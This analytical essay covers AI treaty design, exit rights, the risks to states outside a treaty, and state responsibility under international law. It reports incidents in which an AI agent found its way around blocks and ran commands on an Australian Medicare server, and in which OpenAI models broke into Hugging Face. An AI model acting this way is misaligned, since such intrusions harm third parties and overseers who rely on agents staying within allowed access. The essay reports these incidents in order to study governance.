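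In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and each team wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

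With μ = 1 and enmity (e) at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but with four teams it is still 50 per cent.

By the same reasoning, a state that develops AI alone has nobody to outrun, so it has no reason to neglect safety. W's departure would then be much less dangerous than X's, which starts the race. Each entrant after X adds less to the total risk, so Y and Z have a weaker reason to hold back than in the departure model. The other parties should therefore try hardest to stop the second departure, even if they have failed to stop the first.

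Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. Parties to a treaty need inspections to be confident that nobody is cheating, but years of inspections would also give each state a good idea of its rivals' chips and skills, which it would still have if the treaty collapsed. Sharing information can also lower the risk. When enmity is 0.5, the risk is zero if no team knows any capabilities, 56 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if every team knows everyone's. Since developers usually know a good deal about their own abilities, sharing information among less hostile states could reduce the danger.

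These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most doubtful assumption is that a developer can make its system completely safe by working somewhat more slowly. Scher and colleagues think that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman system safe. If they are right, W could cause a catastrophe even with no competitors and no time pressure. The race model also has only one winner and one possible disaster, whereas several states could each build dangerous systems.

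### The case for letting states leave

Many scholars of treaties think that a right to leave makes agreements possible. A government can't know how a limit will affect it in ten years, so it may refuse to sign, or accept only a very mild limit, unless it can leave if things go badly. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, and argues that, other things being equal, it brings in more states and lets them accept deeper commitments. Such a clause can also prevent violations, because a government that finds a limit unexpectedly burdensome can leave lawfully instead of cheating.

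Koremenos makes a similar argument about treaties with end dates. States may not commit at all if they expect changing circumstances to affect what they gain from a treaty, and an end date insures them against that risk. In a random sample of agreements, end dates were more common where uncertainty was greater and states were more risk-averse.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models the case for escape clauses, which offer a state temporary relief from its obligations. In the model, two identical countries agree to keep trade barriers low, but in each period each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own firms to raise them. Without an escape clause, the countries cooperate until one breaks the agreement, and the other then punishes it forever. A strong enough burst of pressure therefore destroys the agreement.

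With an escape clause, a government under pressure can raise its barriers for one period, accept a penalty that everyone can see, and then resume cooperating. The other country tolerates this because it may need the same relief later. Suppose the largest penalty a government would accept rather than abandon the agreement for good is 5. If the penalty is 3, the government resists a temptation worth 2 but uses the clause when the temptation is worth 4 or 10. If the penalty is 6, it resists the temptation worth 4 but abandons the agreement when the temptation is worth 10. If the penalty is very low, governments would use the clause so often that the agreement would achieve little.

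Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make treaties easier to conclude. States bargain harder over the terms of a longer-lasting deal because they will be bound by them for longer. This is a serious obstacle for an AI treaty. China would have good reason to resist a permanent compute limit that preserved an American lead, but might accept it if it could get relief later.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. Under the main postwar trade agreement, governments used the escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used anti-dumping duties, another form of protection, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the difference to the compensation or retaliation that a government faced if it used the escape clause. Helfer, however, reports later research which found that these penalties, which were supposed to keep the arrangement stable, dwindled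 until they hardly mattered.

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those that required more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal. This suggests that states also value keeping their partners bound, since states that mainly wanted an easy exit for themselves should prefer short notice periods. But only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, had notice periods longer than twelve months, and the study covers signature more than ratification. It also found that states favour the type of clause they have signed before, so some of these choices may reflect habit more than strategy.

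Rosendorff and Milner expected their argument to apply more to some fields than others. They noted that arms control treaties such as the ABM and INF treaties allowed withdrawal but not temporary escape, and suggested that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands in that field. An AI treaty would probably be more like a trade treaty, because it would limit some of the world's most valuable companies, and those companies, their investors and their customers would press for relief. Governments would therefore want an escape clause more than they did in arms control, even though using one could do more harm.

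### Harm that cannot be undone

A temporary escape is tolerable in trade because a government can later lower its tariffs again and compensate the exporters who lost sales. But if W escapes from a compute limit for one year, it keeps the model it trained even after it rejoins the treaty. W's rivals would have to decide whether to match that model, so a temporary exemption could start the same chain of departures as a permanent one.

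Compensation does not work either. Rosendorff and Milner compare escape clauses to the legal idea of efficient breach, in which breaking a contract makes sense if the party that breaks it can pay for the damage and still benefit. In the departure model, W's development reduces the payoffs of X, Y and Z by 4 each and D's by 3, a total loss of 15, while W gains 0.5, so W could not compensate them and still benefit. After a catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to compensate, so W would have to pay in advance, for a risk whose size the parties dispute.

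Repeated use of an escape clause increases the risk. If each escape carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and governments used the clause 150 times, as they did in trade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 78 per cent. The theory of escape clauses assumes a long future in which states can return favours and punish cheats, and each escape would put that future at risk.

The case for exit rights still holds where the alternative is no treaty. If W refuses to join without an exit right, and the other three will not hold back without W, all four develop and D faces the full expected loss of 12 from the start. A treaty that W might leave in five years at least postpones that loss, and safety research might reduce it in the meantime. The insurance argument is therefore strongest when a state is undecided about joining and weakest when it would have joined anyway.

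The fear that makes states insist on a right to leave also makes departures spread. Suppose a state that abstains loses 10, instead of 1, for each rival that develops. X would gain 9.5 by leaving after a single rival had left, so it would value an exit right highly when deciding whether to sign. But Y and Z would gain 8.5 and 7.5 by leaving at that point too, so all three would leave at once. The penalty for leaving would have to exceed 9.5 to keep X in after one departure.

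Drafters can still allow flexibility in parts of the treaty where mistakes are reversible. A party could suspend a reporting duty or a restriction on chip sales for six months without leaving a dangerous system behind. Changes to the compute limit itself would be safer if the parties made them together. Helfer points out that a tool one state uses alone usually reduces uncertainty only for that state, while a tool the parties use collectively generally reduces it for all of them. If the parties raised the limit jointly, no state would fall behind because another had moved first, though D would still have no vote on how much risk they accepted.

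## How refusal and withdrawal expose other states

Frontier AI can endanger state D even though D cannot build it. A developer may lose control of a system. Criminals or governments may use one to attack computers or make biological weapons, and copies may spread through theft or open release. States with frontier AI may also gain power over states without it, or cut off their supply of AI services and chips.

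Two events in June 2026, one in Australia and one in the United States, show some of this happening. Neither involved a treaty, and no state had promised to limit anything, so none had refused or withdrawn. They are evidence of how harm crosses borders but provide little evidence about exit rights.

### An AI agent in an Australian government server

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as searching websites and running code. This one lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal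 for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

The damage to the Australian government's health portal was slight. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the portal holds only aggregated figures on health care use, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the incident unacceptable, because the agent had found a way around the blocks it met. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called it a significant escalation from similar incidents in previous months. OpenAI said its models had taken actions that the company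 did not intend.

For a state in Australia's position, the delay is more worrying than the damage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff find the email | 84 |
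| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The intrusion took about an hour, and Australia's systems did not detect it. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed what it described as billions of test and training runs. Its security team then took another four weeks to email the government. About a week before the email arrived, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report. The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office because of a delay within the Australian government.

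A compute limit would not have stopped this agent, because it ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained. It would only have held back the abilities of later models. A duty to report incidents would have helped Australia more. If a treaty contained both and B withdrew, neither would bind B any longer. D would face more capable agents and would hear about their intrusions later, if at all.

Australia has decided to write its own AI rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions). He also promised a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting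 law and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary at the time.

The bill is due in 2027. It should work reasonably well on companies that want Australian customers. But a developer in state C with no business in Australia could ignore a fine, and C's government might refuse to help collect it.

Existing criminal law is uncertain too. Chiodo wanted governments to enforce existing laws against breaking into computers. However, the report on HeadTopics says the agent broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't prove that the agent's conduct was legal, since the police apparently never tested the question. Intent may be the difficulty, because OpenAI says it did not mean the agent to break in. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct,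 which would avoid the problem of intent.

### Cyber and biological misuse

When people use an AI system as a weapon, the developer, the attacker and the victim can be in three different countries. A state's withdrawal from a treaty increases the risk of such attacks only if its developers then build more capable models or guard them less carefully. A government could leave and still require strict safeguards at home, though one that left to develop AI faster probably wouldn't.

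According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The outlet gives no basis for these figures, so they should be treated as rough. Still, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal lay unread for almost 36 hours, and staff needed several more days to confirm the flaw. An attacker who had found it at the same time would have had days to exploit it.

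D can do more about cyber attacks than about most of the other dangers. It can staff its tip-off inboxes day and night, repair flaws faster and keep its most sensitive systems off the internet. It can also use AI to search its own software for flaws before an attacker finds them, but this requires access to a good model.

The evidence on biological misuse consists mostly of expert judgment. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) describes an Australian study, the AI Legislation Stress Test, in which 64 specialists in AI and public policy assessed five threats. Their highest priority was AI that gives people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. They rated the likely consequence for Australia as "severe", defined as 200 to 1,000 deaths a year or 2 to 20 billion dollars of economic harm, and 42 per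 cent expected worse if the government did not regulate effectively. These opinions come from a report in favour of regulation, but they also date from August 2025, and the models available to an attacker have improved a great deal since then.

Air travelers could carry an engineered disease to D within days of its release anywhere in the world. D can watch for unusual outbreaks, stock treatments and require companies on its territory to screen orders for synthetic DNA, all without frontier AI. These measures would limit the harm from an attack planned abroad but could not prevent the attack.

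Greg Sadler, the Australian study's lead author, made a similar point about domestic rules. Some risks come from how a developer built its model, and he compared holding local businesses responsible for them to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

### Stolen and openly released models

A thief or an open release can put a model in many countries at once. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer the trillion-parameter model described earlier in a little over two hours. Anyone with the file can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Doing so exposes everyone, including the other parties and the state that trained the model.

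The American case from June 2026 shows how much control a developer keeps over a model that stays on its own servers. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order about two of its models, and within about a day it had disabled both for every customer worldwide. If it had published the weights, it could have removed the download page but not the copies people had already made.

C's refusal to join a treaty is worse for other states if C's developers publish their models' weights. A private model in C is dangerous mainly through accidents and the customers its developer accepts. A published model could equip criminal groups in dozens of countries, including D.

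D might still want such releases to continue. Xiaoyin Qu, an AI investor cited in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, suggests that European companies could run Chinese models on their own chips and keep control of them. The Decoder objects that this would replace one dependency with another. That objection is partly right, because Europe would still need China for each new version, but nobody in Beijing could switch off a copy already running in Vienna.

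D can do very little to prevent a theft or a release abroad. An early warning would help it most, because D could then repair its software before attackers had the new model. Even a few weeks would be useful, and a treaty could require its parties to give non-parties that much notice before their developers publish a powerful model.

### Access that another government can switch off

The American order concerned Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted. It required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, used either model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for all users to ensure it complied. The government's letter did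 not explain its concern in specific detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the flaws found with this method minor.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department eased some restrictions on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations, so foreign users did not regain everything they had lost (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Under pressure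 from the same administration, OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

Most customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working, so the direct harm was probably modest. Companies whose own products called the new models automatically were the most exposed, and they had no warning. Even Finke's four-month notice period would have given them until October to prepare.

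Losing access can also make a state easier to attack. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such models offer important benefits for cyber defence and that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and allies, according to Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* (in Greek). The United States was keeping Australians from using two American models for security reasons. One week into that suspension, an agent from another American company broke into an Australian server in the Medicare breach.

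The order was meant to prevent misuse. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, restricting the models would have reduced that risk for D as well as for Americans. Such a restriction can therefore make D safer from attackers while also weakening its defences.

An AI treaty could also have this double effect. If its parties restrict chip sales to outsiders, D may lose access to chips while the treaty holds, and a party that leaves may start selling to D again. If the treaty instead guarantees D access, a party that leaves can cut D off.

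The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment on the scale that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like these. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and back them with credible trade threats.

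Röttger's plan looks more realistic for the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French company Mistral has "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. But a contract with a developer is not enough by itself. Anthropic would have had to obey the order whatever it had promised its European customers, so a government in D would also need a commitment from the American government. The European Union can threaten trade measures to get one, but Kenya can't, so it would have to bargain as part of a larger group or rely on several suppliers in different countries.

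### A wider gap in power

Other countries' AI can harm a state without any accident or attack. If a few countries have AI that speeds up their research, industry and armed forces, they can demand more from everyone else. This happens over years and is much harder to measure than a breach, but several governments and politicians outside the United States and China appear to worry about it more than about accidents.

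The suspension produced many such statements in Europe. The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity for its partners, not a security risk, and that the episode showed why it needed "technological sovereignty" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, wrote that the whole European market had lost access overnight. He argued that a technology made by others and usable only with their permission is a dependency. A French far-right leader quoted in Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* said that nations without their own models would always depend on other powers' choices.

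India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze differences in capability, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. India is outside the new channel between Washington and Beijing, and the article recommends that it use its commercial weight now to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold", before the two powers settle the definitions and present them to everyone else.

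Whether a treaty would freeze the gap depends on its terms. A compute limit alone restrains the leaders first and, as in Miotti's draft, lets others catch up to the same level. India has more reason to worry about the MIRI draft, whose controls on chips and chip-making equipment would make catching up difficult. If China then withdrew and kept its chips, it would move ahead while India remained far behind.

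Australia's government has tried to address both dangers together. Albanese told the United Nations in September that his country wanted to "shape AI development rather than be passively shaped by it", and he used the Medicare breach to argue for international safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) noted that he has also been trying to attract AI investment. A government in this position wants AI companies to come because those with local offices and customers have more reason to obey local law.

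The companies' need for foreign customers gives outsiders some influence. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to pay for training runs and data centres that American revenue alone might not cover. That influence would shrink if AI made the leading states rich enough to do without those customers, so D would do better to bargain early.

### How much of the danger an exit right adds

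Much of this danger would exist even if a treaty did not let its parties leave. A simple calculation with invented numbers can separate that part from the part the right to withdraw adds.

Suppose ten states can build frontier AI, and each one that no treaty restrains adds a 1 per cent chance every year of a catastrophe that reaches D. Parties add nothing while they remain in the treaty. With no treaty, D faces a risk of about 10 per cent a year. (If the ten risks are independent, the exact figure is 9.6 per cent.)

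If six of the ten states would join a treaty they could never leave, four remain outside and the annual risk is 4 per cent. With a right to withdraw, nine join and the risk starts at 1 per cent. Each year, on average, a tenth of the remaining parties leave, and none returns. After t years, 9 × 0.9ᵗ parties are left and the annual risk, in per cent, is 10 − 9 × 0.9ᵗ. The risk is 1.9 per cent after one year, 2.7 after two, 3.4 after three and 4.1 after four.

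D therefore faces less annual risk under the treaty with exit for almost four years, and more after that. Over the first nine years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 30 per cent under either treaty. Because the early risk is lower with exit, the cumulative chance becomes higher under that treaty only from the tenth year.

After four years, the annual risk to D is 4.1 per cent. The state that refused to join, and would have refused with or without an exit right, accounts for 1 point of this, and departures account for the other 3.1. But three of the nine parties joined only because they could leave. Without that right they would have stayed out and added 3 points from the first day, so on these assumptions the exit right has added only about 0.1 points to the annual risk after four years. If all nine would have joined without it, it has added 3.1 points. The harm the exit right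 does to D depends heavily on how many states would have accepted a treaty without one. Nobody can observe that number, and governments that want an exit right have a reason to claim they would refuse to join without it.

The result also depends on how fast parties leave.

| Parties leaving each year | Annual risk to D after one year | Annual risk passes 4% after about | Total risk overtakes the treaty without exit in |
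|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 40 years | Year 89 |
| 5% | 1.5% | 8 years | Year 19 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4 years | Year 10 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2 years | Year 6 |

A rate of 10 per cent a year is very high compared with past treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But an AI treaty would probably lose parties less evenly than the calculation assumes, because one departure can prompt others. D might then have several years at 1 per cent, followed by a jump to nearly 10 per cent.

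Notice periods would delay the rise in risk. If departing states kept to the limit for twelve months after giving notice, every departure would take effect a year later, and the annual risk would pass 4 per cent after almost five years instead of four.

The assumption that each state's risk stays constant is also doubtful. If the risk doubled from the sixth year because developers were building more powerful systems by then, the treaty with exit would become worse overall in the eighth year. If safety research made AI less dangerous over time, the early years would matter most and the exit right would look better.

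A government that fears exclusion more than accidents could still prefer the treaty without exit. Four unrestrained states could compete to sell models above the limit to D under that treaty. Only one state could sell them under the treaty that nine states join, and D would depend on that state for as long as the treaty held.

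## Duties owed to states outside the treaty

State D faces danger from C, which never joined the treaty, and from B after it withdraws. The treaty binds neither, so D would have to base most claims against them on customary international law. The most useful rule there is the no-harm rule, which requires every state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not significantly harm other states. This rule bound B before the treaty existed and still binds it after withdrawal. No international court appears to have applied the rule to AI, so it is unclear how much care it requires of a government whose companies train frontier models.

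### Where the no-harm rule comes from

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) traces the rule against cross-border harm to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes had damaged crops and trees in the United States. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury and limited how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could release. A compute threshold would restrain a private company in much the same way, but the tribunal could set its limit only because Canada had agreed to arbitrate.

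The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is a better precedent for AI than cases about pollution. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. The knowledge requirement makes this duty difficult to apply to AI, because a government may not know what its developers' systems are doing.

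In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising pulp mills on the river between them. The court found in 2010 that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to give notice before authorising the mills, but had not failed in its duty to prevent pollution. The duty to prevent pollution requires due diligence, which means a state must use the means available to it but does not have to guarantee the result. Uruguay did not have to dismantle the mill it had allowed, because the court considered its finding of a breach a sufficient remedy for the missing notice.

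If C licensed and inspected its developers properly and one of them still lost control of a system, C might not have broken any rule. But if C made no attempt to supervise them, it could be in breach even before an accident.

### What the 2025 climate opinion says about non-parties

The climate opinion is not legally binding, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes, but it was unanimous and is the court's fullest account of the no-harm rule. The judges applied the rule to the global climate, which every state affects, and rejected some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one state to another.

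They held that a state must take more care as the probability and severity of the harm increase, and as its wealth and technical capacity grow. It must pass and enforce laws that control private companies. It must also seek the relevant science, and it may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks" just because the science is unsettled. In some cases it must notify and consult the states at risk.

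The passage on states outside the climate treaties matters most for withdrawal. The judges held that customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined. A party that fully complies with the treaties probably meets most of its customary duties. A non-party can meet them by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has the "full burden" of showing that its policies satisfy customary law. The United States became a non-party to the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice that it would leave.

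Applying the same approach to AI would help D a great deal. C could refuse the compute limit, but it would then have to show that its own controls on developers were adequate. B would have to show the same after leaving the treaty.

But the opinion depends on conditions that AI does not meet. Nearly every state belongs to the climate treaties, so the parties' practice is good evidence of what states in general consider proper care. A compute limit accepted by a handful of governments would be much weaker evidence. The judges also set a strict standard because they considered the climate risk "indisputably established", while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. And the duty they described is to protect the environment.

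Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes a new United Nations panel of 40 experts that will assess research on AI's risks. If governments came to trust its findings as they trust those of the climate panel, C would find it harder to call the danger speculative. C could still exempt itself from a future customary limit on compute by objecting consistently while the rule was forming, but it is too late to do the same with the no-harm rule.

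The opinion also suggests that D could have a claim against a party to the treaty. Suppose A keeps every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP but lets a company release an agent that A knows breaks into foreign networks. A has complied with the limit but may still have breached the no-harm rule. D owes the same duty to other states, although it has little to supervise unless it rents data centres to foreign developers.

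### Whether the rule reaches AI at all

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. It combines the duty to protect the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that this principle has spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law.

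The first step of Druzin and colleagues' argument is disputed, as their own footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. In 2007, the scholar Arie Trouwborst argued that its reach in general international law is limited to the environment. The climate opinion, published after the article, supports Druzin and colleagues only partly, because the judges treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state must take to prevent significant environmental harm, a smaller role than the article gives it.

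The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also objected that the precautionary principle can forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A compute limit might delay a system that would have found a cure for a disease, and the principle alone gives no way to choose between the two risks. A person in D might also be unable to rely on C's obligations under the right to life, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or control.

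Lawyers have argued for years about a similar question in cyber attacks. *Back to the Roots*, an article in the European Journal of International Law, reports that there is no consensus on whether a due diligence rule binds states in cyberspace. It warns that a crisis could escalate if the victim and the state an attack passed through disagree about what the law requires. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, describe a patchwork of existing protective duties and object to treating the question as all or nothing. In their view, a state may have to act carefully even if governments never agree on a special rule for cyberspace.

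Their approach seems the most convincing for AI too. The ruling in Corfu Channel did not depend on what kind of object caused the harm, and it would be odd if a government had to warn ships about mines but could knowingly ignore an AI system disabling another country's hospitals. Just Security is more cautious, saying that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed. Inferring a ban on training above a particular size from that duty would be a much larger step.

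### The 2001 articles on prevention

The most detailed version of the no-harm rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm, whether or not the two states share a border. Training that a treaty prohibits is unlawful for its parties, so the articles would matter most to D once B's withdrawal takes effect and the training becomes lawful for B.

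| Article | What the state hosting the activity must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Require its own prior authorisation | The state decides whether to grant it |
| 7 | Assess the possible harm to other states | The articles prescribe no method |
| 8 | Notify states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for a reply | Applies only if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm |
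| 9 | Consult those states on preventive measures if asked | They have no veto |
| 12 and 14 | Share information while the activity continues | It may withhold national security and industrial secrets |
| 17 | Warn of an emergency without delay | The duty falls on the state, which may not know |

Under the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm, if states disagree for six months, any of them can ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. However, the articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the International Law Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. Some of the articles reflect customary law, including the basic duty of prevention, but D could not assume that the six-month waiting period binds anyone.

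The harm must also arise through the activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude harm from economic and similar policies. The limit would therefore also rule out much of what worries governments about a widening gap in power, such as losing trade or bargaining strength to a country with better AI.

### A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system

Suppose a company in C plans a run ten times the treaty's limit, which would take about 116 days on 100,000 chips.

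Under the 2001 articles, C's government would need a licensing system and would have to assess the danger before approving the run. Engineers can estimate how far a gas cloud from a chemical plant would spread, but nobody can predict as reliably whether a model that does not yet exist will escape control. C would not have to notify anyone if its assessment found little risk. D could ask C to reconsider, but only if D had learned of the run and had reasonable grounds for concern.

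If C found a significant risk, it would have to notify practically every country, because an uncontrollable system could cause harm anywhere. It would then wait up to six months, which is longer than the run. That delay would be valuable to D, but C could still approve the run after consulting D and taking its interests into account. C could also withhold the most useful information from D, because a frontier model's design is an industrial secret and often a military one.

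The articles concern risk, so a court could reasonably apply them to training in C if the resulting system might later cause physical harm in D, for example by shutting down power stations. C might argue that training has no physical consequences abroad because it produces only heat and a file, which is correct if the file never leaves the building. The court might also find that too many uncertain steps separate the training from the damage.

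### An AI agent that crosses a border

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would probably fall outside the articles, because it did too little damage to count as significant harm. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers and caused patients to die would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

Unforeseen harm is another difficulty. A 1990s draft by a working group of the International Law Commission had an optional clause for activities that caused significant harm despite carrying no risk of it, but the final articles cover only activities that involve such a risk. A government could therefore argue that the articles do not apply when an agent meant for research breaks into a foreign server, because it could not have foreseen the break-in.

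The defence that a state could not have foreseen the harm is getting weaker. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents' conduct affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability now that such incidents have begun. He was discussing lawsuits against companies in the United States, but the same public record would make it harder for a government to claim surprise.

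Governments may still know too little to warn anyone. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". An incident qualifies only if it causes more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involves deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to disclose several of its agents' intrusions.

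Under the climate opinion, a state must have laws and enforcement that let it supervise hazardous activities. If that standard applies to AI, a government that does not require developers to report intrusions may be breaching its duty of care by remaining ignorant of them. Washington therefore might not be excused by saying that it cannot pass on a warning it never received.

### Proving that a state is responsible

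International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the conduct of its home state. It does so if the state directs or controls that conduct, but courts have required effective control of the particular operation. Regulation, subsidies and ordinary government contracts would not be enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that if a government agency runs an AI system, the system's acts count as the state's, however autonomous the system is.

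D can avoid this problem by accusing B of failing to regulate. The International Court of Justice took this approach to private polluters, holding that a state's failure to regulate them is its own conduct. Verfassungsblog (2024) discusses a similar duty to protect as an alternative to attributing an AI system's acts directly to a state. B's withdrawal would not be unlawful in itself, so D would have to identify what care B failed to take afterwards. The developer and B's government would hold most of the evidence.

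According to the climate opinion, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no damage. D needs to prove causation only if it wants reparation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) divides causation into the questions of whether the harm would have happened without the conduct and whether the law should hold the state answerable for it.

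Even identifying the source can be hard. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without discovering which model was responsible. They found out when OpenAI told them. D might never identify the source if the developer in C stayed silent.

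The causal link is even weaker for openly released models. Suppose criminals in a fourth country remove the safeguards from a model published in C and use it to attack D. C could reply that the criminals would otherwise have used a similar model from somewhere else. D would have a stronger case if C's model was the only one capable of the attack. The climate opinion allows a court to divide responsibility among several states, but D would still have to connect its loss to each state's failure.

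### Courts and compensation

Even if D has a strong case, the International Court of Justice can decide it only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that particular dispute. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1986, and China has none in force. D could not sue either country there over AI unless a treaty between D and the defendant gave the court jurisdiction or the defendant agreed to the case.

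The judges in the climate case held that any state can invoke a breach of the duty to protect the climate system, even if it has suffered no injury, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop but cannot claim compensation for itself. A court might extend this right to cases where an AI system endangered everyone, but it would still lack jurisdiction over a state that had refused consent.

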